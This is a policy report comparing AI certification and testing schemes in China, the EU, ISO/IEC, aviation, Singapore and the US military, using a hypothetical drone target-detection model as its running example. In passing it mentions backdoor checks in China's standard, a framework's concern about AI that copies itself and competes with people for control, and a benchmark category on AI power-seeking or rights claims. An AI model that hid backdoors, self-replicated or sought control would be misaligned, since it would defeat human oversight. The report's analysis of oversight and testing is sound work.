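
### Mandatory tests and voluntary ones

To release a chatbot in China, a company may well need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, but it does not need a CAICT certificate. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, describes how the CAC made it compulsory to register AI models and test them before deployment. Companies had registered 401 generative language models with the CAC by June 2025, more than 70% of them for particular industries, according to the *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) from CESI, a state standards institute.

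| Scheme | Who runs it | What it covers | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing of generative AI | CAC | Mainly political and other risks from content | Yes, for services that could sway public opinion |
| Basic safety requirements for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025 | Standards committee TC260 | Training data, model outputs, safety measures | A recommended standard that supports registration |
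| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 and the cybersecurity body CNCERT | Risks and principles | No |
| Safety standard for automated driving | National standard | Cars with automation at levels 3 and 4 | Yes |
| CAICT evaluations | CAICT, with the AIIA | Varies by test | No |
| New safety benchmark | Another institute under the industry ministry | Six dimensions, including robustness | Under construction |

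For most of the past five years, the CAC's main concern has been political, to prevent AI from disrupting the state's existing controls on online content. According to Sheehan, it has been widening its attention over the past two years or so to include psychological harm, cyberattacks and AI agents.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, gives the technical detail for these tests. Testers sample a model's output, and at least 90% of the sample must be free of all 31 listed risks. Providers must also reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". They must regularly check the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), a check that an armed force would want too.

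The 90% threshold is clear, public and easy to check, unlike much AI policy, but a model can still pass with faults in one out of ten sampled outputs. The clauses on accuracy and reliability contain no threshold. To improve "reliability", a provider must use technical measures to give the output a sensible format and more valid content, so that it is more helpful to users. This fairly describes a good chatbot answer, but it has little in common with NSPM-11's definition of reliability. A military buyer who compared only the English words would wrongly conclude that the two governments were asking for the same thing.

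The standard handles refusals better than CAICT's Safety Score does. It requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. But a provider would have to decide whether a question about how to breach a bunker is "obviously extreme", and a civilian provider would probably have the model refuse it.

TC260, the committee behind the standard, also wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 with CNCERT and released it on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run *China Daily*, reports that the framework has a new principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, and an addendum that calls for ultimate human control. The framework does not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control.

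This concern is serious, but it differs from an overworked analyst's. A test for it might check whether a model tries to copy itself to another computer. The drone model would pass easily because it only draws boxes around vehicles, even if its analysts had little control over it. The framework is also a list of risks and principles rather than a test. According to Sheehan, it now serves as the road map for batches of technical standards, many of them led by a new TC260 working group on AI safety. Some of these standards may eventually give certifiers a way to measure control.

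Automated cars are closer to the drone, because they have to recognise what is in front of them and act on it, and a mistake can kill someone. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a national centre for industrial-control security, reported in August that China had issued its first compulsory safety standard for automated driving at levels 3 and 4. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4 it needs no such help within its operating conditions. China has left the rest of the AI field to a mixture of content rules and voluntary tests. A general AI law might change that mixture, but in May the centre reported only that the government would speed up its research into one.

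The number of testers is growing. Beijing opened its own data and AI security testing centre in March 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026). In June, the state's information-security evaluation centre, CNITSEC, published *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南（人工智能安全类一级）* (2026), a guide to applying for a qualification for companies that provide AI-security services. The qualification covers the company and its services, so it resembles a management-system certificate more than a product certificate.

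CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of existing institutions that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called the association's creation pivotal for the governance of advanced AI in China. A year later, Sheehan was unsure whether the association had any power beyond that of its members.

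The South China Morning Post reported in 2026 that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is part of the same ministry as CAICT, was recruiting companies and experts to build another safety benchmark. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and combine automated stress tests with human oversight. It will include 31 risks in five categories. The national standard, which the centre helped draft, also lists 31 risks, so the benchmark probably builds on the same list.

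The centre argued in its notice that current frameworks fail to meet complex governance needs. It had a new project to promote, and may have meant foreign frameworks as well as Chinese ones. Even so, in 2026, five years after CAICT started certifying, an institute under the industry ministry thought the ministry still lacked an adequate standard test.

### How mature is CAICT's programme?

When Sheehan judged the work unready for military decisions, he described it as in its infancy. CAICT has since tested far more products and assessed more difficult properties. Whether the programme has matured depends on how well it provides what a buyer would need before relying on its certificates: independence, a published method, enough tests, results that others can repeat, disclosure of failures, and some follow-up after certification.

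CAICT is formally independent in the ISO/IEC sense of a third party, because it neither supplies the models nor buys them for its own use. But it works closely with the industry it tests. The safety benchmark paper *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has nine authors from Alibaba and two from CAICT, and Alibaba made nine of the 15 models that CAICT graded that July. The benchmark was a separate project from the grading, and the spread of grades that summer suggests that CAICT does not simply please its partners. Still, CAICT's parent ministry is responsible for promoting AI in industry, so CAICT needs to show that its testers can fail an important company without facing consequences.

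CAICT has published part of its method, including the question categories and the formulas for the two 2024 scores, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found two obvious typing errors in the benchmark diagram. The errors make the wording of a category on "AI consciousness" uncertain, because the Chinese for "appeals for rights" differs by one character from an expression for seeking power. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* considers "appeals for rights" more likely, while Ding's newsletter has "appeal for power". These are different problems, and a buyer should be able to tell which one the laboratory tested.

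A bank of 7,343 questions is large enough to test a chatbot with adequate precision. An even split over 12 categories would put about 610 questions in each. If a model gave bad answers to 10% of the questions in a category, the true rate for questions of that kind would be roughly between 7.5% and 12.5%, allowing only for chance. This estimate applies only to questions like those in the bank, which are all in Chinese.

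The tests are much weaker on repeatability. CAICT reported the first scores without saying which model received which, so an outsider could run the same questions on Qwen but would have no published score to compare the result with. The rounds are also hard to compare with each other, because CAICT renamed and rearranged categories during 2024, reported only hallucination in its May 2025 update, and graded coding models two months later. Some of this change is sensible, since a fixed test becomes less informative as developers learn to pass it, but a buyer cannot use these results to track one model's safety from year to year.

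The worst gap is in the disclosure of failures. Most of the results in the November 2025 report are also anonymous, although CAICT did name R1, so it has no absolute rule against naming. Anonymity is useful in a voluntary scheme because fewer companies would apply if a bad grade appeared beside their name. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites experts who said that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, to show customers that their products are good, which a medium-risk rating would not do. In March 2024, a Chinese technology site announced a pass by Baidu's cloud business under a headline that began "Highest level!".

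The buyer therefore hears about good results but seldom about bad ones. A product without a certificate may have failed the test or never taken it. This missing information matters when 11 of 15 models have a medium or high risk.

A tester can name the model it assesses and publish what it finds. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, a newer model from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), and finished 22 days after the model's release in June 2026. CAISI (2026) names the model and gives the main findings, including that it was probably the most capable model of its kind that anyone could download. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's consent, because the company had released the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. CAISI also had no reason to avoid embarrassing a foreign competitor, and it issued no certificate. CAICT could publish results for China's many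 open models in the same way without losing applicants, because it can test those models without an application.

ChinAI calls CAICT "the clear standout in terms of regular updates" among three Chinese safety evaluations. Regular updates are a strength, but each new round tests whoever signs up, which is different from monitoring the products CAICT has already certified. A company whose model got worse after an update would have little reason to volunteer for the next round.

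CAICT does not claim to have solved these problems. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT's January report on AI safety governance, says that safety defences for AI are still exploratory and that testing is becoming more difficult. It is comparing AI with ordinary cybersecurity, where testers have decades of practice. The programme has run for five years and catches real faults, so "infancy" is now too harsh a word for it. But it is still immature at telling buyers which products failed, which is what they most depend on it for.

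### Do the Chinese armed forces use these certificates?

Some people associated with the programme have military connections. When the AIIA set up a working group on the ethics of science and technology, almost all the experts guiding it came from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with especially close ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). One of the seven, Beihang University, also helped draft the national standard for generative AI.

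These connections don't show that the PLA relies on the certificates when it buys equipment. The same universities also do a lot of civilian research, and an ethicist can advise an industry alliance without having any role in military purchasing. Companies cite commercial customers as their reason for taking part, and the standard that Beihang helped write covers services offered to the public. Better evidence would be the PLA asking bidders for a CAICT certificate in a tender, or a purchasing rule that lets a certificate replace some of the PLA's own tests.

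A company might still include a certificate in its bid to promote itself. If the maker of the drone model attached a CAICT certificate, the PLA officer reading the bid would first need to find out which of CAICT's many tests the company had passed, and with which version of the model. He would then have to ask the company for the full test report, because the published results might not name the model.

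## What do other civilian schemes certify?

An officer buying the drone model for a European army is unlikely to find a CAICT certificate in the bid. He is more likely to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the company and, in a year or two, perhaps an EU declaration of conformity for the model. Outsiders can read the rules behind these two documents, which is a clear advantage over CAICT's certificate. But like CAICT's certificate, neither would show whether the model can find a lorry from a drone. An aviation scheme comes closest to providing that kind of evidence among civilian schemes, but its main standard is still a draft.

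### Auditing the company

The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 cover matters such as leadership, planning, daily operation and the review of results. An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Certifiers such as DQS audit a company in two stages, checking first that the documents exist and then that the staff follow them. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

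At the company that makes the traffic model, the auditor might pick one complaint from the traffic authority and follow it from the first email to the corrected model. He might ask who approved the latest version and read the test report that person relied on. He would be checking that the company tests its models as its own procedure requires. He would not run the model on any video himself.

To limit conflicts of interest, the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, the supplement for these auditors, bars a certifier from advising its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk (ISO/IEC, 2025). The certifier also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. Its audit team must know the client's technical area, such as computer vision.

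The same draft shows how indirectly an audit examines the product. The length of an audit depends first on how many people work on the AI, with adjustments for other factors, so a small team with a very difficult model may get a short audit. A certifier must carry insurance, but a note adds that "this is not product liability". The insurance covers only damage that results from a failure to meet the management standard.

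Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, tried to measure how much such an audit misses. They broke the standard into 159 audit questions and applied them to a company they had invented, Meridian Robotics, which makes mobile robots. Meridian had a sound emergency stop and had measured its robots' stopping distances. But nobody there monitored how well the AI models performed in service, and the company had not defined how people should oversee the robots. It still met 143 of the 159 requirements. By a measure that Surve and colleagues devised, only 49 of those 143 came with strong evidence of monitoring, improvement and coordination.

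Meridian is fictional, so these figures don't show how common the problem is among real companies. Its audit also found seven major failings, which a certifier would normally require the company to correct before issuing the certificate. The subject matter of the questions is more informative. Of the 159 questions, 127 concerned how the company as a whole was run, and only 32 concerned a particular part of the robots or their supervision, such as the sensors, even though the robots could run somebody over.

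An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows what an auditor could miss. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then carried out a programmed pull-over with the pedestrian still underneath. The software had lost track of where the pedestrian was, and the remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre ended. Cruise could not have been certified at the time, because ISO and IEC published the standard two months later. An auditor could have confirmed that a company like Cruise had remote staff, a procedure for them and records of their training, but would have had to time their response to discover that the car would finish moving before they could act.

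*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that the standard does not address whether staff understand the system they manage. Engineers at the traffic company could follow every step for approving a retrained model without knowing why it confuses vans with ambulances.

The certificate can still be accurate and useful. The published version of the auditors' rules (ISO/IEC, 2025) allows a product certifier to use a management certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice. That seems the right use for it, because the product certifier could accept the auditor's findings about the company and spend its own time on the model.

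### Declaring a product safe under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly by their use. Its strictest duties, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that already need outside safety approval, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in the Act, including hiring, border control and the safe operation of road traffic. A model that only counts cars for a traffic survey would probably not be high-risk, but the same model probably would be if a traffic authority relied on it to keep junctions safe by controlling the lights.

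Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually its developer) must carry out a conformity assessment. The provider checks its own quality management and compares the system's technical file with the Act's requirements on data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It then signs a declaration and puts a CE mark on the system. For most of the listed uses, including road traffic, the provider does all of this alone. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that the Act requires external audits only for certain high-risk systems, such as those used for biometric categorisation.

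Even in biometrics, a provider may assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must generally go to a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and the technical file. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory.

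Most high-risk systems will therefore carry what ISO/IEC calls a supplier's declaration, rather than a certificate. An army that trusted the CE mark on a traffic-light model would be trusting the developer. The developer would at least risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it breached its duties. CAICT can't threaten companies with such a penalty.

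The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no numerical thresholds. Providers must state their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Harmonised standards should make "appropriate" more precise, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards and, according to *Can AI be Auditable?*, draw on international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. But ISO/IEC 42001 is not itself a harmonised standard, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, so certification to it does not give a company that presumption.

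CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline in 2025. The first of the main standards to reach public comment did so that October. It covers quality management, which again concerns the company more than the model. The delay was a large part of the Commission's case for postponing the high-risk duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until the relevant date, a buyer has no right to expect a high-risk declaration.

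An armed force may never have that right. Article 2(3) excludes systems that are sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. According to the Act's preamble, this is because national security is the responsibility of member states and because international law is the more suitable framework where lethal force is involved.

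If the traffic company adapts its model for drones and sells that version only to the army, the Act does not apply to that version. If the company sells one system for both purposes, the preamble says the Act applies, but the provider would still assess the system for use at junctions. A defence ministry could ask for the same technical file in its contract, and probably should, because the file would contain the accuracy figures and known limits that a CE mark leaves out. The ministry would have to check them without a European regulator's support.

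### How aviation plans to approve a trained model

Aircraft engineers normally justify software by tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. They cannot do this with a neural network, because no engineer wrote the rule it uses to tell a tank from a tractor. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the standard that the two aviation bodies are drafting together, describes this as the gap the standard should fill. Under their approach, called "learning assurance", the developer has to justify the data, the training and the tests instead.

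Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. They break the requirements for a system into requirements for its parts on the way down, then test the parts, and finally the whole, against those requirements on the way up. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean proposed a W, which is two Vs in a row. The first covers training a model, and the second covers installing it in an aircraft.

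*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by the Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, works through the first V for two hypothetical military systems. One is very similar to the drone model: it finds trucks, tanks, missile launchers and other targets in infrared images from a drone, and passes them to a person who decides what to do.

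The engineers first specify that the system must work by day and night, in all four seasons, in deserts, mountains, towns and forests, and on the coast. It must also withstand decoys that imitate real targets. From these conditions they derive quotas for the pictures. For example, a third must show night and a fifth must show forest. One picture in ten must contain a decoy, rising to four in ten in the set that tests robustness. No picture may appear in more than one set, so the developer cannot test the model on pictures used to train it. The developer then trains the model and measures its performance on the unseen pictures, with separate tests for robustness and for how far the model's stated confidence can be trusted.

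This is much closer to what the drone force needs than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, because a reader can see which conditions the test covered and question them. For example, the system has to work in the desert, but the picture quotas cover only snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and towns. Unless "rocks" includes sand, the quotas leave out a required terrain. The review in the W-shaped process should catch this kind of omission, but a buyer could not catch it if the scheme kept its quotas secret.

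The quotas have another weakness for a military user. In the example, 84% of the pictures contain a target, but a drone may fly for hours over empty fields. Like the traffic model on the country track, a model that raised few false flags in the test could raise mostly false ones in use. The percentages are only illustrations, but a force that adopted them would also have to test on realistic footage.

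The second V addresses the risk, left open by the traffic certificate, that a model will behave differently once the force has shrunk it to fit the drone. Flaherty explains in *Getting to trust AI* that the developer has to verify that the installed software keeps the trained model's properties when it runs on real aviation hardware, which has limited memory.

This is harder than it sounds because many developers run image models on graphics processors, whose makers treat much of the design as a trade secret. One such chip comes with 650 kilobytes of built-in code that affects how it manages power, and Flaherty writes that without the maker's full cooperation, nobody can predict how the chip will react to its surroundings. The current advice in aviation is to use programmable chips that certifiers can inspect. An army that puts a commercial graphics processor in a drone has the same problem,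 even if nobody requires a certificate.

The more dangerous a failure would be, the more evidence a developer must produce. Aviation has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. De Cacqueray and colleagues put their target-recognition system at E. This is correct under aviation's rules, which cover only faults that could endanger the aircraft or people through the way the aircraft flies. A misidentification that led to a strike on an ambulance would not count. They still recommend the full process for the sake of the mission, but an army that adopted the aviation scale unchanged would require the least evidence for a system that helps choose targets.

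### The limits of the aviation standard

The first issue of the standard will apply only up to level C, so developers cannot use it for functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It also covers only models that were trained on examples labelled with the right answers and that stopped learning before installation. A system that keeps learning in flight has no fixed function to certify. The drone model qualifies because people drew boxes around the vehicles in its training pictures and its parameters no longer change, so it always returns the same boxes for the same picture. Flaherty reports that the US aviation regulator prefers to call such a model "machine-learned" rather than "machine learning".

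This first issue would mostly not cover language models and the AI agents built on them, since developers train them largely by other methods. The committee plans to include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, in a later issue.

SAE International and EUROCAE also left information security and human factors, two of the subjects armed forces care about most, out of the first issue. A developer could follow the standard faithfully and produce no evidence about how the system withstands hackers or how two analysts cope with forty flags a minute. Separate groups are working on reports about both subjects.

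Even within its scope, the method depends on somebody listing the right conditions, which can be difficult at sea or in the air. Flaherty describes a trial in which an autonomous Royal Navy vessel, crossing an empty stretch of the Solent at speed, stopped instantly for a helicopter that was about to fly past its bow at 100 feet. The helicopter carried the kind of transmitter that ships use to report their position, so the software treated it as a vessel doing 100 knots. Giving way would have been right for a very fast boat, but presumably nobody had listed helicopters among the things the vessel might meet.

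Military secrecy adds to the difficulty. De Cacqueray and colleagues warn that a customer may be unable to tell the supplier where and how it will use a system. The supplier would then collect the wrong pictures and verify the model against the wrong conditions, even if it followed every step of the process correctly. They suggest involving the customer in the training and generating artificial pictures to fill the gaps. They also expect an enemy to change its decoys more often than civilian procedures can approve a new version.

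The standard is unfinished, so nobody can yet claim to meet it. The joint committee began work in 2019. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more that August. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as "Draft", with a new target of 31 December 2026.

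The regulator, EASA, is not much further along. It proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, with general requirements on assurance, human factors and ethics. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not answered them. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA's guidance goes further than the joint standard, and since June it has covered reinforcement learning and advanced automation. However, following the guidance is not yet an established way to get approval. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the transport department's library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

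Europe's military aircraft are outside EASA's authority in any case. Each country regulates its own, though adapting civilian standards is common practice.

### Voluntary schemes with public criteria

In 2022 Singapore's media and technology regulator launched AI Verify, a cheaper scheme made up of published criteria and free software that companies run on their own models. The criteria cover 11 principles. The software measures three of them (fairness, explainability and robustness), and the company answers questions and supplies documents for the rest, including human oversight. To test an image model for robustness, the company can add blur, noise, fog or snow to its pictures and count how many more mistakes the model makes. The traffic company could test its model on snow this way in an afternoon.

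AI Verify sets no pass mark, and nobody outside the company has to check the result, so its report is not a certificate. Singapore's officials acknowledge this and say that a tested system may still carry risks. The lack of a certificate matters less to a military buyer than it might seem, because the buyer could run the same tests with its own drone pictures if the company gave it access to the model.

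The German research organisation Fraunhofer has published a catalogue for assessing AI systems. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a detailed questionnaire that an assessor works through step by step. The assessor then has to argue, using the answers as evidence, that the system meets each requirement. This is close to an assurance case, the form an army would need.

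The paper applies the catalogue to software that reads emotions from faces. This is an awkward choice for self-certification, because the AI Act puts emotion recognition in the biometric group, where a developer without harmonised standards to follow needs a notified body. The catalogue would still help that developer prepare. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) raises the more general difficulty that retraining can change a system's behaviour, so someone has to repeat the evaluation each time.

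Other schemes share several of CAICT's limits. A company can keep a bad CAICT grade private, and it can do the same with a failed ISO/IEC 42001 audit because certifiers treat audit reports as confidential. Like CAICT, the other schemes here were not designed for the drone force's claim, except for the Airbus engineers' adaptation of the aviation draft. CAICT differs more in how heavily it emphasizes content and how often it rearranges its categories. The other schemes have stable rules that anyone can look up, though not always for free. ISO/IEC charge 159 Swiss francs for the auditors' rules alone.

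| Scheme | What it covers | Who tests | Robustness | Human control | After a change | Claim a military user could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management of AI | The company tests its models; an outside auditor checks the process | Documented | Documented | Yearly audit, without a retest of each new version | The supplier has working procedures for risks and faults |
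| EU AI Act, most listed uses (from December 2027) | One system, by the provider's own declaration | The provider | Provider must test, but the Act sets no figure | Designed in and documented | New assessment after a substantial modification | Stated accuracy and known limits for the civilian use |
| EU AI Act, biometrics without harmonised standards (from December 2027) | One system and the provider's quality management | The provider; a notified body reviews and may test | As above | As above | Notified body assesses substantial modifications | As above, with an outside check |
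| Aviation, ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | A trained component, as part of an aircraft system's approval | The developer, for review by the aviation authority | Measured within listed operating conditions | Outside the first issue | Developer retrains offline and verifies again | Performance in listed conditions, on the installed hardware |
| Singapore's AI Verify | One model, without a certificate | The company | Measured, without a pass mark | Documented | Company may rerun the tests | Error rates under blur, fog or snow, which the buyer can repeat |
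| Fraunhofer catalogue | One system, through evidence and argument | The developer or an assessor | Depends on the evidence supplied | Depends on the evidence supplied | Evaluation needs repeating after retraining | The structure of the argument, with military evidence put in |

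## What must a military know before it deploys an AI system?

An American unit that wanted the drone model could not simply accept the traffic certificate. In the US, several offices examine a new system, each for a different risk. They check whether it meets its specification, whether ordinary soldiers can use it, whether it is safe, whether hackers could get in, and whether it is lawful. A few weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials. All these offices belong to the buyer, so their approvals are not certification in the ISO/IEC sense.

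The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a detailed public account of the evidence these offices need. It offers nonbinding advice on testing machines that act physically without continuous human control, such as undersea vehicles. It excludes decision aids like the drone model, and a companion guide covers AI models on their own. But the guidebook treats a target detector as one component of a larger machine, and its advice on testing such components would suit the drone model well.

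### Developmental testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the system. It begins with the requirements, which are harder to write for a machine that makes its own choices. The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers who know little about autonomy may require the arm both to touch no objects and to grasp the tool, which is itself an object. If they list the objects to avoid instead, the arm will eventually encounter one that isn't on the list, and if they state only a general aim, testers have nothing to measure.

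A force would also struggle to write requirements for the drone model. "Find military vehicles" is too vague to test. A list of tanks and army lorries is testable, but it omits a farmer's pickup with a machine gun bolted to the back.

The tests range from cheap to expensive. Testers first run large batches of tests on the detector and its camera alone. Simulations that run faster than real time can put the software through vast numbers of situations. The testers then run the software on the computer it will use in service, to check that its answers arrive in time. Next, they fly the real aircraft against simulated threats, and then on a closed range where they control what it meets. The Department of Defense acknowledges that cheap tests cover so many situations only because they simplify them, and that the most realistic tests are too slow and expensive to cover many.

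The department therefore wants testers to use early results to choose later flights. If simulations show that the drone model always finds lorries on open roads and never finds them under dense trees, a flight over either would teach the testers little, so they would send the drone to the edge of a wood. If the model does much better or worse there than in simulation, the simulation probably contains a mistake, which the testers would correct before running the batch again.

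Because the testers picked the borderline cases for those flights, a commander should not expect the same success rate on an ordinary day. He needs to know where the model works and where it fails. The department also wants testers to report the conditions in which they are unsure how the system will perform.

In what the department calls task-based certification, testers approve a system only for tasks it has shown it can do, much as they would qualify a human operator. They might first approve the drone model to find lorries on open roads by day, then later approve it for towns or night flights.

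All of this depends on data that the testers may not get. The department expects some vendors to claim that important data is proprietary and refuse to share it. Adversaries also hide their plans and tactics and try to mislead observers. Testers cannot film next year's enemy convoy in the way that a laboratory working for a traffic authority can film a junction.

### Operational testing

For major programmes, US law requires operational testing before full production. This is a field test under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. Staff of the contractor that built the system may take part only to the extent that they would in a war. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads a separate office in the Pentagon, judges whether the test was adequate and the system effective, and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

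The drone model would go to analysts from an ordinary unit, working a night shift with other feeds to watch. Some faults appear only at this point, because parts that work separately can fail together. The guidebook mentions an acoustic communications array that could interfere with a sonar sensor on the same vehicle. The drone model might draw its box correctly, but the flag might take 20 seconds to reach the targeting staff's map. By then, a lorry travelling at 60 km/h would have moved more than 300 metres, and something else might be where the map shows the lorry.

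But the legal requirement applies to major programmes, and the drone model would probably be a small software purchase. Its operational test would then depend mostly on the Pentagon's own rules, which officials can waive.

### Safety, cybersecurity and law

For the safety review, engineers follow a military standard, MIL-STD-882E. They list the hazards, rate how severe and how likely each one is, reduce them where they can, and ask an official to accept the remaining risk, with higher risks going to more senior officials. How thoroughly they must check the software depends on how severe the hazard is and how much control the software has. The drone model only informs people, so it would rank low on control, just as it ranked at the bottom of the aviation scale. That ranking is reasonable only if the analysts actually check the model's flags.

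The Department of Defense says that when a machine acts without an operator, much of the responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It adds that ensuring safety gets harder when a programme saves time by using commercial software with little evidence about its safety functions, as an army would do if it put the traffic model on a drone.

An authorising official must also agree to let the system run on military networks. This "authorization to operate" concerns the damage an intruder could do through the system, so a model that misses most lorries could still receive it. It also cannot replace tests against an enemy, who could jam or fake the drone's radio link, or make small changes to what the camera sees, without breaking into the system.

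A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. A buyer could usefully ask the traffic company for the same record.

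Military lawyers review new weapons as well, though they may not count the drone model as one.

### When senior officials must approve a weapon

DoD Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review for weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part both times. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The directive also requires realistic testing, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour, and tests of whether engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data.

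The drone model would not need this review, because a person chooses the targets. It generally would need the review if the force put it in a munition that attacks whatever the model flags. The model and its test scores would be the same in both cases, so a certificate for the model could not show which approvals the force needs.

Neither the directive nor the guidebook sets a pass mark. The Department of Defense argues that numerical thresholds in policy soon go out of date, and that people start designing systems to meet or avoid them. The directive instead focuses on the decision to select and engage a target, and the 2012 version needed only minor changes in 2023. This approach makes sense for lasting policy, but as with NSPM-11's definitions, someone still has to set the thresholds for each weapon.

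The department also concedes that no established standards exist for testing its AI ethical principles. The guidebook describes a system that could save lives in an operation about to start, but that has behaved in unintended ways several times and has not been tested in some of the conditions it will face. It leaves open whether a commander may ethically use the system. More testing would help the commander decide, but the decision may have to come before the testing is finished.

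The directive is under revision. In NSPM-11, issued on 5 June 2026, Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September. The new version was still not public late that month, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a South Korean article based on Washington Post reporting. It seems not to have appeared by early November either.

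Much of what the US military must know before it deploys an autonomous weapon depends on what happens to the rule that such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 version. According to Mondaq, the update could radically change American policy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would rather update the existing definitions than overhaul them, because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

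Besides the wording on predictability and reliability, the late edits to the UN experts' text removed a requirement that a person review targets chosen by AI before an attack. Anonymous sources told the Post that American and Russian diplomats led these edits, and the Post noted that the current American directive contains similar provisions. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article on the same reporting, suggests that the edits could show how Washington means to regulate its own forces. The edits are weak evidence of that, since a government may keep a rule for its own forces that it rejects in an international text.

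Trump also ordered standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October, but it is unclear whether these exist yet. If they cover AI that does not fire weapons, they could matter more to the drone model than the directive does.

### What the traffic certificate leaves open

The traffic certificate touches on some of what these offices examine, but only in its civilian form.

| Question | What the traffic certificate covers | What the force would need to test |
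|---|---|---|
| Mission | Counting vehicles | Whether the flags help staff find what the commander is looking for |
| Terrain | City junctions, from a mast, in daylight | Farm tracks, woods and towns, by day and night, from the drone's height |
| Enemy action | Drivers with no reason to hide | Nets, decoys and disguised vehicles, set up by testers who play the enemy |
| Degraded communications | A fixed camera with a steady connection | Video that freezes, arrives late or stops when the enemy jams the link |
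| Integration | The authority's counting software | Whether each flag reaches the right map with the right place and time |
| Operator workload | Nobody has to act on each vehicle | How many flags two tired analysts can check properly |
| Cost of errors | Every missed vehicle counts the same | Missed launchers and wrongly flagged buses, counted separately |

The last row can change whether a model is acceptable without changing its score. Suppose 100 vehicles pass below the drone and five of them are missile launchers. A model that finds the other 95 but none of the launchers meets the traffic requirement, even though it misses the only vehicles the force was looking for.

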